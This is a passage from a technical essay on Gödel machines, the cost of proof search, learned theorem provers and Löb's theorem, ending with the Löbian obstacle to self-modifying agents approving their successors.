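With a proof limit of 1,000 bits, the set-up phase would take about 10³⁰⁷ steps. Suppose the machine runs for 10²¹ steps and a technique of 10 instructions can find the short proof in a million steps. BIOPS finds the technique after about 10¹⁸ steps. Even if the machine gives half its time to the set-up and the search takes as long as the bound allows, it spends about 98% of its lifetime pressing the lever. AIXItl alone would still be in its set-up phase at the end and would have earned nothing.

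A Gödel machine therefore doesn't have to do all the computation its initial solver would require. AIXItl can't avoid that computation in the same way, because it can't interrupt its own set-up. The example also shows that a technique for a useful rewrite is sometimes short, although this isn't guaranteed in general.

But the search is short because the axioms almost state the answer. A designer who knew about the lever could have written a solver that pressed it from the start. The machine would be more useful if its axioms implied a good strategy that the designer had not noticed. For example, long before anyone found Strassen's method of multiplying matrices, the rules of arithmetic implied that it works. A machine with the right axioms could discover such a method, but the proof would probably be much longer than the one about the lever, and every additional instruction in the proof technique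 would multiply the search time by 16.

### No cost, a single cost or a cost in knowledge

A Gödel machine that starts with BIOPS still needs brute-force search when no short proof technique is available. Schmidhuber promises only those reductions in computation that the machine can prove.

A weaker claim is that the machine needs the brute-force search only once. Schmidhuber suggests this when he writes that the limits of O( ) optimality "need not be an issue any more" after the machine has found a useful rewrite early on. But Hutter's algorithm also incurs its largest constant only once. The designs differ when they need a longer proof. Every ten additional bits multiply the work of Hutter's searcher by about 1,000, whereas a Gödel machine that has improved its searcher may find the longer proof with much less work. It must finish the first search to get that far, though, and no machine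 would last through a search of 4 × 10¹⁶ years. Until it finds the first rewrite, it performs no better than its initial solver and has less time to spend on the task.

In the cases of the lever, the Towers of Hanoi and the added axioms, the designer's knowledge replaces the search. Under BIOPS, any hint that doubles the probability of the right technique halves the search time. Reducing the search from 4 × 10¹⁶ years to one second therefore takes 80 doublings, or 80 bits of information. Those bits fit in about ten characters of text, but a designer who didn't know them would face 2⁸⁰ possibilities. Schmidhuber calls the search time of an optimal searcher "a natural measure of initial bias".

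A general theorem about the machine's instructions can shorten the proofs of many rewrites, including ones the designer never considered. Better axioms would help Hutter's searcher too, but unlike a Gödel machine, it can't extend the axioms its designer wrote.

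## How hard proofs are to find, and what learned provers change

The search times calculated so far are for one searcher, BIOPS. A better searcher could be much faster, but logic and complexity theory set limits on every searcher.

### Proofs of unpredictable length

A searcher can't calculate in advance how far to search before giving up, because no computable function of a theorem's length, however fast it grows, bounds the length of the theorem's shortest proof. Pudlak (1998) explains this result in *The Lengths of Proofs*. For example, some theorem of n symbols has no proof of 2^(2^n) symbols or fewer.

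There is a bound on how long a search can take to find a proof, but nobody can compute it in general. Suppose a program searches for a proof of some statement and halts when it finds one. The longest running time among all programs of the same length that eventually halt is called a Busy Beaver number. If the search is still running after that many steps, the statement has no proof. *Computer Runtimes and the Length of Proofs* (2012) points out that Busy Beaver numbers therefore limit the length of proofs. They can't be computed in general because they grow faster than any computable function.

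An unsuccessful search is therefore hard for a Gödel machine to interpret. If the searcher has worked on a target theorem for a million steps and found nothing, the theorem may be false, true but unprovable, or one step away from a proof. A machine with a finite life can still set a deadline, since a proof that arrives after t₁ is useless, but it then misses some rewrites whose benefit it could have proved.

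The length of a proof also depends on whether the searcher may use lemmas. The "cut" rule of formal logic lets a proof establish an intermediate formula and then use it, even if that formula appears nowhere in the final theorem. Gerhard Gentzen showed in 1935 that logic does not need this rule. A searcher that avoids it has far fewer options, because it never has to invent a formula. But Pudlak notes that removing cuts can lengthen a proof by more than any fixed number of repeated exponentials, so for some theorems the narrower search is hopeless.

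### Gödel's letter to von Neumann

An agent with limited time only needs to know whether a proof of at most n symbols exists. A machine can always settle this by trying every string up to that length. On 20 March 1956, Gödel wrote to the mathematician John von Neumann to ask how much faster the best possible machine could be.

*The Gödel Letter* (Gödel, 1956) defines φ(n) as the number of steps that such a machine needs, in the worst case, to decide whether a formula has a proof of n symbols. Gödel states that φ(n) is at least k · n for some constant k, and he thinks it quite possible that it grows no faster than k · n or k · n². A mathematician could then choose an n so large that, if the machine found nothing, "it makes no sense to think more about the problem". The machine would replace the mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, except for setting up the axioms, according to a footnote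 in Peter Clote's translation of the letter, quoted in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021). Designers of a Gödel machine would also have to set up its axioms.

The letter came to light around 1989, and Urquhart (2014), in *Von Neumann, Gödel and Complexity Theory*, writes that its question can be seen as the first formulation of the P versus NP problem. P is the class of problems that a machine can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a machine can check in polynomial time. Finding a proof of at most n symbols is in NP because proofs are quick to check. It is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) lists Sudoku, jigsaw puzzles and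 the travelling salesman problem as other NP-complete problems. Finding such a proof remains NP-complete in propositional logic, which has only connectives such as "and" and "not", according to Buss (1995), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs II*.

Buss also proved Gödel's lower bound, which Gödel had stated without proof. Suppose a machine M could always decide the question in fewer than δ · n steps, for a small enough δ. Buss constructs a formula F that states "M does not accept this formula within δ · n steps". If M rejects F, then F is true, and a record of M's short computation gives a proof of F with at most n symbols, so M should have accepted it. If M accepts F, then F is false and has no proof, so M should have rejected it. M is wrong in both cases, so no such machine exists.

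The proven lower limit therefore grows in proportion to n, while brute force takes about 2^n steps if each symbol is a bit. For a proof of 100,000 bits, Gödel's optimistic k · n² would be 10¹⁰ steps with k = 1, and brute force would take about 10³⁰¹⁰³. Nobody has proved which figure is closer to the number of steps required. Buss argues that Gödel was too optimistic, because mathematics is inherently difficult for people and machines, even working together, and some of this difficulty lies in questions about proofs of moderate length. His argument from experience is plausible, though its premises come close to assuming the conclusion.

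NP-completeness also concerns the worst case. Sudoku is NP-complete when the grid can have any size, but people solve newspaper puzzles every day. No one has proved whether the target theorems are among the hard cases.

Even if P equals NP, BIOPS alone would gain little. It runs every program, so it would also run the fast prover, and its search time would grow only polynomially with the length of the proof. But if the fast prover had 1,000 instructions in the 16-instruction language, that search time would include a constant factor of 16¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10¹²⁰⁴. To avoid this factor, someone would have to discover the prover and build it in.

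### Stronger axioms can shorten proofs

Gödel had already published a result on the length of proofs in 1936. It concerns a series of systems that begins with Peano arithmetic. The next system can also reason about sets of numbers, the one after that about sets of such sets, and so on. Gödel stated that each system has much shorter proofs of some theorems that the previous one can prove, so much shorter that no computable function can bound the length of the old proof in terms of the new one. He never published his argument. As Buss recounts, other logicians later proved the result, first with length measured in symbols rather than in steps, as Gödel had measured it.

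Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski found a short argument in 1971 that covers a single new axiom. Let T be a system that contains basic arithmetic and A a statement that T can't prove. Suppose some computable function f did limit how much longer proofs in T are than proofs in T with A added. Then a machine could decide whether any statement P follows from T together with "not A":

1. P follows from T and "not A" exactly when T proves "A or P".
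2. With A as an axiom, "A or P" has a very short proof, whose length depends only on the lengths of A and P.
3. If T proves "A or P" at all, it therefore has a proof no longer than f allows, and the machine can check all proofs up to that length.

But no machine can decide what follows from a consistent system with this much arithmetic, so f doesn't exist.

The argument doesn't assume that A is true. A false axiom that doesn't produce a contradiction shortens some proofs as dramatically as a true one, so a Gödel machine can't treat shorter proofs as evidence that an axiom is safe to adopt. The unlimited savings require an axiom that the old system can't prove, so the machine can't get them by adding theorems it has already derived. The machine's designer has to supply a reason for believing the new axiom.

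Some changes to a formal system shorten proofs with less risk. Gödel–Bernays set theory covers classes as well as sets, but it proves exactly the same statements about sets as ZF, the standard set theory (in Pudlak's version, with the axiom of choice), so moving to it adds no false theorems about sets. Pudlak shows that some of these shared theorems have vastly shorter proofs in the larger system. In his example, proof length grows in proportion to n² in Gödel–Bernays and like a power of a tower of n twos in ZF. A tower of five twos is 2^65536, which has almost 20,000 digits.

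The known examples are artificial. Mathematicians can't prove that ordinary theorems, such as the four-colour theorem, lack short proofs in standard set theory. A proof that a rewrite is useful might be just as short without stronger axioms.

Pudlak's results also imply that a system can have a short proof that a statement is provable even when every proof of the statement itself is enormous. An agent could save much work if it could infer P from a proof that P is provable. To do this for every P, it would need the soundness schema, "if the system proves P, then P". By Löb's theorem, a consistent system cannot prove every instance of this schema about itself.

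### Problems without a fastest program

Speed is the most obvious thing for a self-improving program to improve, but Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that some computable problems have no fastest program. For some yes-or-no problems, every program p can be replaced by another program that takes at most the square root of p's time on all but finitely many inputs. That program can be replaced by a faster one in the same way, and so on. If the first program takes 10¹⁶ steps on some large input, the second might take 10⁸ and the third 10⁴. Every program takes at least one step, so the speedups can't continue indefinitely on any one input, and later ones must begin at larger and larger inputs.

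This is compatible with Hutter's fastest algorithm, which is eventually at most about five times slower than the best provable time limit, because some faster programs have no such proof. When Hutter's algorithm is applied to one of Blum's problems, it is itself a program for that problem, so it has a rival that takes only the square root of its time. If the formal system could prove the rival correct, with a tight time limit that is quick to calculate, Hutter's algorithm would have to run within about five times the rival's time on large inputs. It can't, so the system has no such proof. Hutter concludes that the restriction to provable programs is essential. He also notes that the series of faster and faster programs is not computable, so no machine could work through it systematically.

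Schmidhuber mentions Blum's theorem when he concedes that some environments and utility functions never allow a target theorem. He describes the theorem as based on "certain incomputable predicates", but the problems it covers are computable. He answers that a Gödel machine ignores improvements it can't prove and can still use provable improvements to any part of its software. The machine also doesn't need a fastest program, because a speed-up that begins with inputs too large to occur in its lifetime brings no reward.

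### What Rice's theorem leaves open

Rice's theorem, from the early 1950s, concerns properties of what a program computes, not of its text. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general test can decide which do. For example, no test can tell, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly. For any program R, one can write a new program that runs R, ignores the result and then sorts its list. The new program sorts correctly exactly when R halts, so such a test would also decide whether any program halts, which is impossible.

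This rules out a test that gives the right answer for every program, but programmers can and do prove that particular sorting programs work. A proof searcher may find such a proof too. A Gödel machine only needs its positive answers to be right, because it can leave its software unchanged when the searcher finds no proof.

The improvements with proofs might still all be trivial, but Schmidhuber replies that Rice's theorem uses an extreme notion of triviality. Scientists consider many results in computer science important even though they concern properties that are trivial in this sense. He adds that a typical Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life, so the infinite range of inputs in Rice's theorem is irrelevant to it.

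The second reply makes many questions decidable, but answering them can still take a lot of computation. A subroutine that reads 128 bits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, far too many to test one by one. A general proof that covers infinitely many inputs may be much shorter than a check of the finite number that could occur. The machine would then have to search for the kind of proof that Schmidhuber's reply seemed to make unnecessary.

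*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. It argues that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself. The question is decidable for one fixed, finite system, but the preprint classes it as PSPACE-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

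Gumbau Mezquita concludes that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. The theorem doesn't support this conclusion for an agent that chooses its own changes. Such an agent can limit itself to changes it has proved safe, which means giving up many harmless ones but doesn't require an algorithm that judges every possible change. The preprint itself treats proof-carrying code, software that comes with a proof of its safety, as this kind of sacrifice.

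### How much guidance can help

None of these theorems requires a searcher to try candidates blindly. Suppose a proof has m steps and the searcher proposes the right step with probability q each time. If it starts over after each failure, it needs 1/q^m attempts on average.

| Chance of the right step | 30 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 10³⁶ | 10¹²⁰ | 10¹²⁰⁴ |
| 0.5 | 10⁹ | 10³⁰ | 10³⁰¹ |
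| 0.9 | 24 | 38,000 | 6 × 10⁴⁵ |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 23,000 |

Better guidance greatly reduces the number of attempts needed to find a proof, but for any fixed chance q below 1 of choosing a right step, that number still grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Real provers can save work by returning to an earlier step instead of starting over, and their chance of choosing a right step varies within a proof.

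Lemmas can change how the number of attempts grows with the length of the proof. With q = 0.9, a proof of 1,000 steps is out of reach. If the searcher can divide it into ten lemmas of 100 steps and prove each separately, it needs 38,000 attempts for each, or 380,000 in total, because the attempts for the parts add up instead of multiplying. But the searcher must first think of the right lemmas, and these may not resemble anything in the theorem.

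### Learned provers

A learned prover uses a neural network trained on proofs to write proof steps in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which checks every step against fixed rules. A bad suggestion therefore wastes time but can't produce a false theorem. The apply-rule instruction gives a Gödel machine the same protection, so it could use an untrusted neural network to propose proof steps.

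The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025. With 32 attempts per problem, it proved 82.4% of the 244 test problems in miniF2F, a collection drawn largely from school mathematics competitions. With 8,192 attempts per problem, 256 times as many, it proved 88.9%, or about 16 more problems. On PutnamBench, which uses problems from a difficult North American undergraduate competition, it solved 49 of 658.

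By December 2025, ByteDance had reported that its Seed-Prover 1.5, which builds proofs from lemmas that Lean has already checked, solved 88% of PutnamBench. The system also solved 11 of the 12 problems in that year's Putnam competition within nine hours, but only 33% of a set of PhD-level algebra problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof had needed up to three days for some problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. These searches are long by human standards but far shorter than brute force would take, so guided search avoids exponential search time on many problems that people find hard. But these problems have proofs of moderate length, and the results don't show how search time grows for much longer ones.

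Proofs about software are closer to what a self-rewriting agent needs. Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 programming tasks in Lean, tests whether a model can write a program, a specification and a proof that the program meets the specification. The best general-purpose model in the original tests produced fewer than 5% of the proofs at the first attempt. This result is probably a poor guide to how later systems perform, since the best PutnamBench score rose from below 10% to 88% within a year.

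Large programs have required far more work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a proof that the C code of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, does what its specification requires. The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The work on proofs took around 20 person-years. The proof assumed that the compiler and the hardware worked correctly, much as a Gödel machine assumes its hardware axioms.

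### From a library theorem to a target theorem

Some of this should carry over to a Gödel machine. In the earlier example of a faster subroutine, the searcher had to show that the old and new versions give the same results and that the new one takes half as many steps. A learned prover could plausibly prove both, because they are ordinary statements about two short programs.

The rest of the target theorem is less like the theorems in a mathematics library, which are short, fixed statements that remain true however long the proof takes. The target theorem refers to the machine's state at time t₁, and a proof found too late is worthless. The theorem also compares expected rewards in an environment that the axioms may describe only loosely. In the example with two buttons, no axiom connected past rewards with future ones, so there was no proof to find and a better prover would not have helped.

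Benchmarks also supply the statement to prove, usually one that people already know how to prove. A Gödel machine has to invent the rewrite itself, and most rewrites it tries will make things worse or change nothing. The target theorem for such a rewrite is false, so a sound system has no proof of it. Much of the prover's time may therefore go into searches that can't succeed.

A learned prover also makes the machine harder to reason about. The value of not switching includes everything the present searcher might still find. With BIOPS, accounting for this means reasoning about a few lines of code. If the searcher contains a neural network with hundreds of billions of parameters, the initial-state axioms have to describe all of them, and the proof may have to put a bound on what the network could discover later. Such a proof is easy only if it can rely on a simpler fact, such as the existence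 of a lever that already gives the maximum reward.

### Where the cost of training falls

Training does much of the search before the machine starts. In the language with 16 equally likely instructions, choosing a particular technique of 30 instructions takes 120 bits of information. A network that gives each correct instruction a probability of 0.9 supplies about 115 of them. Those bits come from the computation used in training and from the people who wrote the proofs and problems the network learned from.

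The designer trains a prover once and can spread that computation over many proofs and many machines. Hutter's search does not get better at finding proofs as it checks more of them, whereas a network trained on one set of theorems can often help prove others. Training helps a particular machine more when the theorems it must prove closely resemble the training material. Existing libraries contain mathematics and some software proofs, but hardly anything about the expected utility of rewriting a prover.

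A machine could also train the network while it runs. It would never run out of practice problems, because it can generate questions about what any piece of its code does over the next hundred steps, and state2theorem lets it check some of the answers. But the training would take time that the solver could have used to earn reward. Unless the initial software already included such training, the machine would first have to prove that the training was worthwhile, using whatever searcher it had at the start.

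Training does not guarantee that the network will find a proof, even a short one. The designer can keep the guarantee of BIOPS by splitting the search time equally between BIOPS and the network. If the network does not help with a theorem, the search then takes at most about twice as long as with BIOPS alone.

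## Löb's theorem and why a prover cannot vouch for its equal

It would often be useful for a self-improving agent to prove that whatever its successor proves is true. But if both use the same consistent formal system, that system contains no general proof of this, so a better proof searcher would not help. This follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

### From Gödel's theorem to Löb's

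Let T be a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic, and let the box now mean provability in T. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is then:

If T is consistent, then T does not prove "not □(0=1)".

Löb's theorem began with a question about self-reference. Gödel's work on incompleteness uses a sentence that asserts its own unprovability. As *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) recounts, the logician Leon Henkin asked about sentences that assert their own provability instead. Such a sentence H is equivalent to □H. It would be true if T proved it and false if T didn't, and neither case looks contradictory. Löb showed that T always proves H, by way of a more general result:

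If T proves "if □P, then P", then T proves P.

H meets the condition because T proves that H and □H are equivalent.

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) separates the two senses of provability that the theorem uses. "T proves P" is a statement made from outside T that a proof of P exists in T. □P is a sentence of arithmetic that T can use inside its own proofs. The theorem requires T itself to prove "if □P, then P", so it isn't enough for people to believe this about T.

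For a sound system, "if □P, then P" is true for every statement P. But by Löb's theorem, a consistent system can prove this implication only for statements P that it also proves. Suppose a mathematician proved, within Peano arithmetic, that if Goldbach's conjecture is provable in Peano arithmetic, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, the conjecture itself would then be provable in Peano arithmetic.

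### The proof, line by line

The proof relies on three facts about provability, known as the derivability conditions.

1. If T proves P, then T proves □P. The proof of P has a code, and T can verify the code by calculation.
2. T proves "if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q". Anyone who has a proof of "if P, then Q" and a proof of P can join them and add one step to get a proof of Q, and T can prove this about its own proofs.
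3. T proves "if □P, then □□P". This is condition 1 as a theorem of T. Condition 1 applies once T has actually proved P, whereas condition 3 lets T reason from the mere supposition that a proof of P exists.

The proof also needs a sentence L that refers to itself:

L ↔ (□L → P)

L amounts to "if T proves this sentence, then P". The method used to write a self-printing program yields such a sentence for any P. Logicians call the general result the diagonal lemma.

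Every line in the middle column below is a theorem of T.

| Line | T proves | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □P → P | assumption |
| 2 | L → (□L → P) | definition of L |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → P)) | line 2 and condition 1 |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → P) | line 3 and condition 2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □P) | line 4 and condition 2 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | condition 3 |
| 7 | □L → □P | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □L → P | lines 7 and 1 |
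| 9 | L | line 8 and definition of L |
| 10 | □L | line 9 and condition 1 |
| 11 | P | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 2 to 7 hold for any P, true or false, and show that if T proves L, then T also proves P. The assumption is used only at line 8, to get from "P is provable" to "P". Line 8 is what L asserts, so T proves L, and therefore P.

The second incompleteness theorem is the case of Löb's theorem where P is 0=1. T proves that 0=1 is false, so "if □(0=1), then 0=1" is equivalent in T to "not □(0=1)", the statement that T is consistent. If T proves its own consistency, it therefore meets Löb's condition and proves 0=1, which makes it inconsistent.

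Löb's theorem is more of a problem for an agent than Gödel's because it applies to each statement P separately. An agent might not need to establish that its system is consistent in general, only that the system is right about something specific, such as the effects of opening a valve, but Löb's theorem applies to those statements too.

Löb's theorem can also be used to show that two programs will cooperate. Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays a game once against another program, can read the other's code, and cooperates if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. Let P be "two FairBots cooperate with each other". If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find a proof that the other will cooperate, and so will cooperate itself. Peano arithmetic therefore proves "if □P, then P". By Löb's theorem it also proves P, so the two programs cooperate. The condition is easy to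 meet here because a proof of P causes P to be true, whereas a proof that a valve is safe to open does not make the valve safe.

### An agent that builds an agent

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff applied Löb's theorem to self-modifying agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They call a design "tiling" if its agents approve building very similar agents with the same goal, which then approve building more such agents, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

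Yudkowsky's announcement, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, explains why such an agent might use proofs. If each rewrite carries its own small risk of disaster, the risks accumulate. At 0.1% per rewrite, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 rewrites is about 63%. Proofs from true axioms don't add such a risk with each rewrite.

The simplest version has two agents, A1 and its possible successor A0, and a goal G that is either achieved or not. Suppose G is "the reservoir does not overflow this year", and A0 would operate the gates. Both agents use the system T. For an action b, such as opening gate 3 on Tuesday, let b → G mean "if A0 does b, then G".

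A0 does b only if it has found a proof in T of b → G. (The draft also lets A0 take actions that provably change nothing of importance, so it can safely remain idle.) A1 can verify this by reading A0's code. It might see, for example, that the gate motors get power only after a proof checker has accepted a proof of the right form. A1 can therefore prove in T:

for every action b, if A0 does b, then □(b → G)

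To approve A0, it has to prove something slightly different:

for every action b, if A0 does b, then G

The step that would take A1 from one to the other is

□(b → G) → (b → G)

This is an instance of T's soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, if T is consistent, it proves this instance only if it already proves b → G.

T would therefore have to prove in advance, for each action, either that it achieves G or that A0 won't take it, whether the action is opening gate 3 on Tuesday or closing every gate during a flood. If A1 could settle all these cases, it would not need to rely on A0's proofs. An agent that could predict its successor's actions in detail would already be as smart as the successor, so an agent has to reason about a smarter successor in abstract terms. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which introduces a later paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, calls this the Vingean principle.

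If A1 can't settle the cases one by one, it can't approve A0, even though A0 reasons exactly as A1 does. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Löbian obstacle. If A1 itself found a proof that opening gate 3 was safe, it would open the gate. It can rely on any proof it has checked, but it can't prove that all the proofs it hasn't seen will be right.

Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, attributes the difficulty to this need to affirm every judgement the second agent might make. The difficulty disappears if the second agent only supplies proofs and may not act, because the first agent can then check each proof. For the reservoir, A0 would send its proof about gate 3 to A1, and A1 would open the gate. But A1 would then have to stay in charge for ever, which an agent that rewrites itself can't do because the old version no longer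 exists after the rewrite.

Leaving the code unchanged doesn't avoid the problem either. Fallenstein and Soares treat doing nothing as a rewrite into an identical agent. An agent that postpones a decision until tomorrow depends on its own future proofs just as A1 depends on A0's.

### Adding the missing axiom

The designer might add the soundness schema to T as a set of new axioms. This produces a stronger system, but the new axioms state only that T is sound. To cover the stronger system, the schema must refer to the system that contains it. The diagonal lemma makes it possible to write such axioms, but the resulting system meets Löb's condition for every P, so it proves every P and is inconsistent.

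Restricting the axioms to the statements the agent needs doesn't help. In the model that Fallenstein and Soares use, an agent replaces its default action only if it finds a proof that another action has at least as high an expected utility. Suppose the new axioms state only that all such proofs about the successor's choices are right. By Löb's theorem, the system then proves that every action is at least as good as the successor's default, so the successor could justify replacing its default with any action.

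*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* objects that the agent doesn't need an axiom. To act on its own proofs, the agent must already believe that its logic is sound, and this belief lies outside the logic. According to the essay, the belief should also cover proofs from any other source, which would remove the obstacle.

An agent that acts on proofs relies on a soundness it can't prove, but in A1 this reliance is only a rule: do b after finding a proof of b → G. A1 needs a proof to approve A0, and the rule gives it no premise to use in one. The essay's solution therefore requires a different rule for action, and the obvious candidates fail. Suppose the rule counts an action as acceptable if it achieves G or if T proves that it is acceptable. T then proves, from this definition, that any action it proves acceptable is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T proves that every action is acceptable, including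 closing every gate in a flood, because the definition makes each claim of acceptability a sentence much like Henkin's.

### A ladder of systems

A system can't prove its own soundness schema, but a stronger system can. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic or standard set theory. T₁ is T₀ plus the soundness schema for T₀, T₂ is T₁ plus the soundness schema for T₁, and so on. The schema also covers formulas with a variable: for every number n, if the lower system proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. If T₀ is sound, so is every system above it.

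If A1 uses T₇ and A0 uses T₆, the missing step is available because A1's axioms include the statement that if T₆ proves b → G, then b → G is true. A1 can therefore approve A0, but A0 can only approve a successor that uses T₅ or lower. In this example, from Fallenstein and Soares, the agent can rewrite itself seven times. It then uses T₀ and can't justify another rewrite in the same way.

Starting with a higher-numbered theory only delays reaching T₀. An agent that began with T₁₀₀₀₀₀₀ and rewrote itself once a second would get there in less than 12 days.

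The ladder can continue past all the finite numbers by using ordinals, which extend counting to infinite positions. The first infinite ordinal is ω, followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and eventually ω · 2. T_ω contains the axioms of every system with a finite number, so an agent that uses it can approve a successor that uses any one of those systems. If it chooses the system numbered one trillion, its descendants can make at most a trillion further rewrites. Starting at ω · 2 allows two such choices, first of a system numbered ω + n and later of one with a finite number. No starting point allows unlimited rewrites, because every descending sequence of ordinals is finite.

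This limit matters less for an agent with a finite life. A machine that runs for 10¹² steps can't rewrite itself more than 10¹² times, so a ladder with 10¹² levels above T₀ would be enough. If the designer didn't know the lifetime in advance, the first agent could start with T_ω and choose a level after finding out. The more serious problem for these agents is that every successor must use a weaker system than the agent that built it.

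### What a weaker system cannot prove

Goodstein sequences illustrate what is lost when an agent that uses T₁ builds a successor that uses T₀, where T₀ is Peano arithmetic. A Goodstein sequence starts with a number written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written in the same way. Replacing every 2 with a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next number. That number is then written in powers of 3, and replacing every 3 with a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the one after it. The sequence continues this way, with the base rising by 1 at each step.

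Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, which is 2², the next term is 3³ − 1 = 26, followed by 41, 60 and 83. This sequence also reaches 0, but the number of steps it takes has more than 121 million digits.

Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic can't prove this, although it can prove it for each starting number separately. Peano arithmetic even proves that, for every n, there is a Peano arithmetic proof that the sequence from n reaches 0. But it can't infer from the existence of these proofs that what they prove is true. T₁ can, because its soundness schema covers Peano arithmetic, so T₁ proves that all the sequences reach 0.

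Suppose an agent must prove that a subroutine always halts before installing it, and the subroutine takes any number from a user and runs that number's Goodstein sequence to the end. An agent that uses T₁ can prove this, but if it builds a successor that uses T₀, the successor can't. The successor can only approve runs for particular numbers, each with its own proof.

This particular loss doesn't occur if T₀ is standard set theory, which proves Goodstein's theorem. But each step to a weaker system loses at least the proof that the weaker system is consistent. Some theorems that remain provable can also require vastly longer proofs, by the argument of Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski, because each system contains an axiom that the next one can't prove. A successor might therefore run faster than its parent and still need far more time to find some proofs.

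### A difficulty in one formalism

In the abstract of their draft, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attribute the obstacle to building the formalism "in the most straightforward way". They don't claim that it makes self-improving AI impossible, and they offer technical methods that let a successor keep its parent's strength, though they say these only partly address the underlying puzzles. When Yudkowsky announced the draft, he warned that it was unreviewed and might contain mathematical errors, and described its content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

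In the announcement, Yudkowsky defends the work by analogy with chess. A description of perfect play with unlimited computing power is a long way from a practical chess program, but someone who couldn't give even that description would be confused about the game. Similarly, someone who can't describe a stable self-modifying agent with unlimited computing power is probably far from building one with limited computing power. He concedes that the analogy may not hold.

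A critic in the discussion below the announcement argued that there may be so many possible models of AI, perhaps 10¹⁰, that work on any one of them is unlikely to matter. Someone replied that although nobody needs to solve the Löb problem to build a generally intelligent machine, a precise formalism at least lets researchers state exactly what it fails to do. That is a fair defence of the research, but it gives no estimate of how likely a real system is to meet the obstacle.

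Fallenstein and Soares make a stronger case for the relevance of the Löbian obstacle. They accept that reasoning about the world in formal logic is unrealistic, but they consider logic a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and expect self-improving systems to use it whenever they need very high confidence in a property of their next version. They also expect similar problems in frameworks without formal proofs. According to MIRI, their later paper calls it unlikely that real agents would base their behaviour entirely on proofs, but uses proof-based agents as the best available formal model of abstract reasoning. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) still describes Löb's theorem as a serious obstacle for agents that must prove their actions meet a criterion, and turns to agents that maximise expected utility.

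## Whether the Löbian obstacle stops a Gödel machine

Like A1, the agent that could not approve its equal, a Gödel machine acts only on proofs and may install a successor that does the same. Schmidhuber's paper does not cite Löb's theorem, but it answers the closely related question of what prevents later rewrites from being destructive if the first rewrite can replace the proof searcher.

### One proof for every level

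Schmidhuber answers that the machine carries out the first rewrite only if it is provably useful for all the rewrites that follow from it. A second program could improve how a first one learns, a third could improve the second, and so on without end. In his view, a Gödel machine doesn't need a separate guarantee for each level, because a proof of a target theorem collapses them into one. Zhang and colleagues repeat this claim when they classify the machine as a strong self-improver, meaning that it improves its own ability to improve.

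Like Theorem 4.1, the claim follows from the definition of utility. But a true target theorem covers only the total effect of the later rewrites, so one of them can still be harmful. Suppose a rewrite brings 1,000 extra units of utility and then leads to another that loses 200. The target theorem for the first rewrite is still true because the machine gains 800 units overall.

The claim also describes what a proof would establish, without showing that the machine can find one. The obvious proof would be that the successor will rewrite itself only after proving that the change is beneficial, so its changes will be beneficial. This infers truth from provability. If the successor uses the same formal system as the machine, Löb's theorem blocks the inference.

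### What the proof has to contain

Soares (2014), in *Tiling agents in causal graphs*, lists conditions that let one proof-based agent approve another. Each agent has a fallback, the default action that it replaces only with one it has proved to be at least as good. The parent uses a formal system T and the successor a system T′. The parent must prove four statements in T:

1. The successor departs from its fallback only when T′ proves that the other action is at least as good.
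2. The successor's fallback is at least as good as the parent's.
3. T′ is right whenever it proves such a comparison.
4. The parent's action really does install the successor.

The parent can establish statement 1 by reading the successor's code. Statement 4 may be too strict for a physical machine, since a cosmic ray could corrupt the new program. Soares shows that the parent can instead account for possible failures when it compares the two fallbacks.

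Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 10 units. The successor will face one of two situations with equal probability, and its fallback would earn 8 units in one and 14 in the other, an average of 11. If the successor's proofs are right, its departures from the fallback can't lower this average, so the parent can approve the successor. But if the successor wrongly proved that an action worth 0 was better than the fallback worth 14, the average would fall to 4. To rule this out, the parent needs statement 3, which it can't prove in general when T′ is the same as T.

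A contributor to *AI reflection problem* points out that a Gödel machine averages only over possible states of its environment and has no method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements. It therefore can't get around the obstacle by giving its own soundness a probability of, say, 99.9% and calculating expected utility from that.

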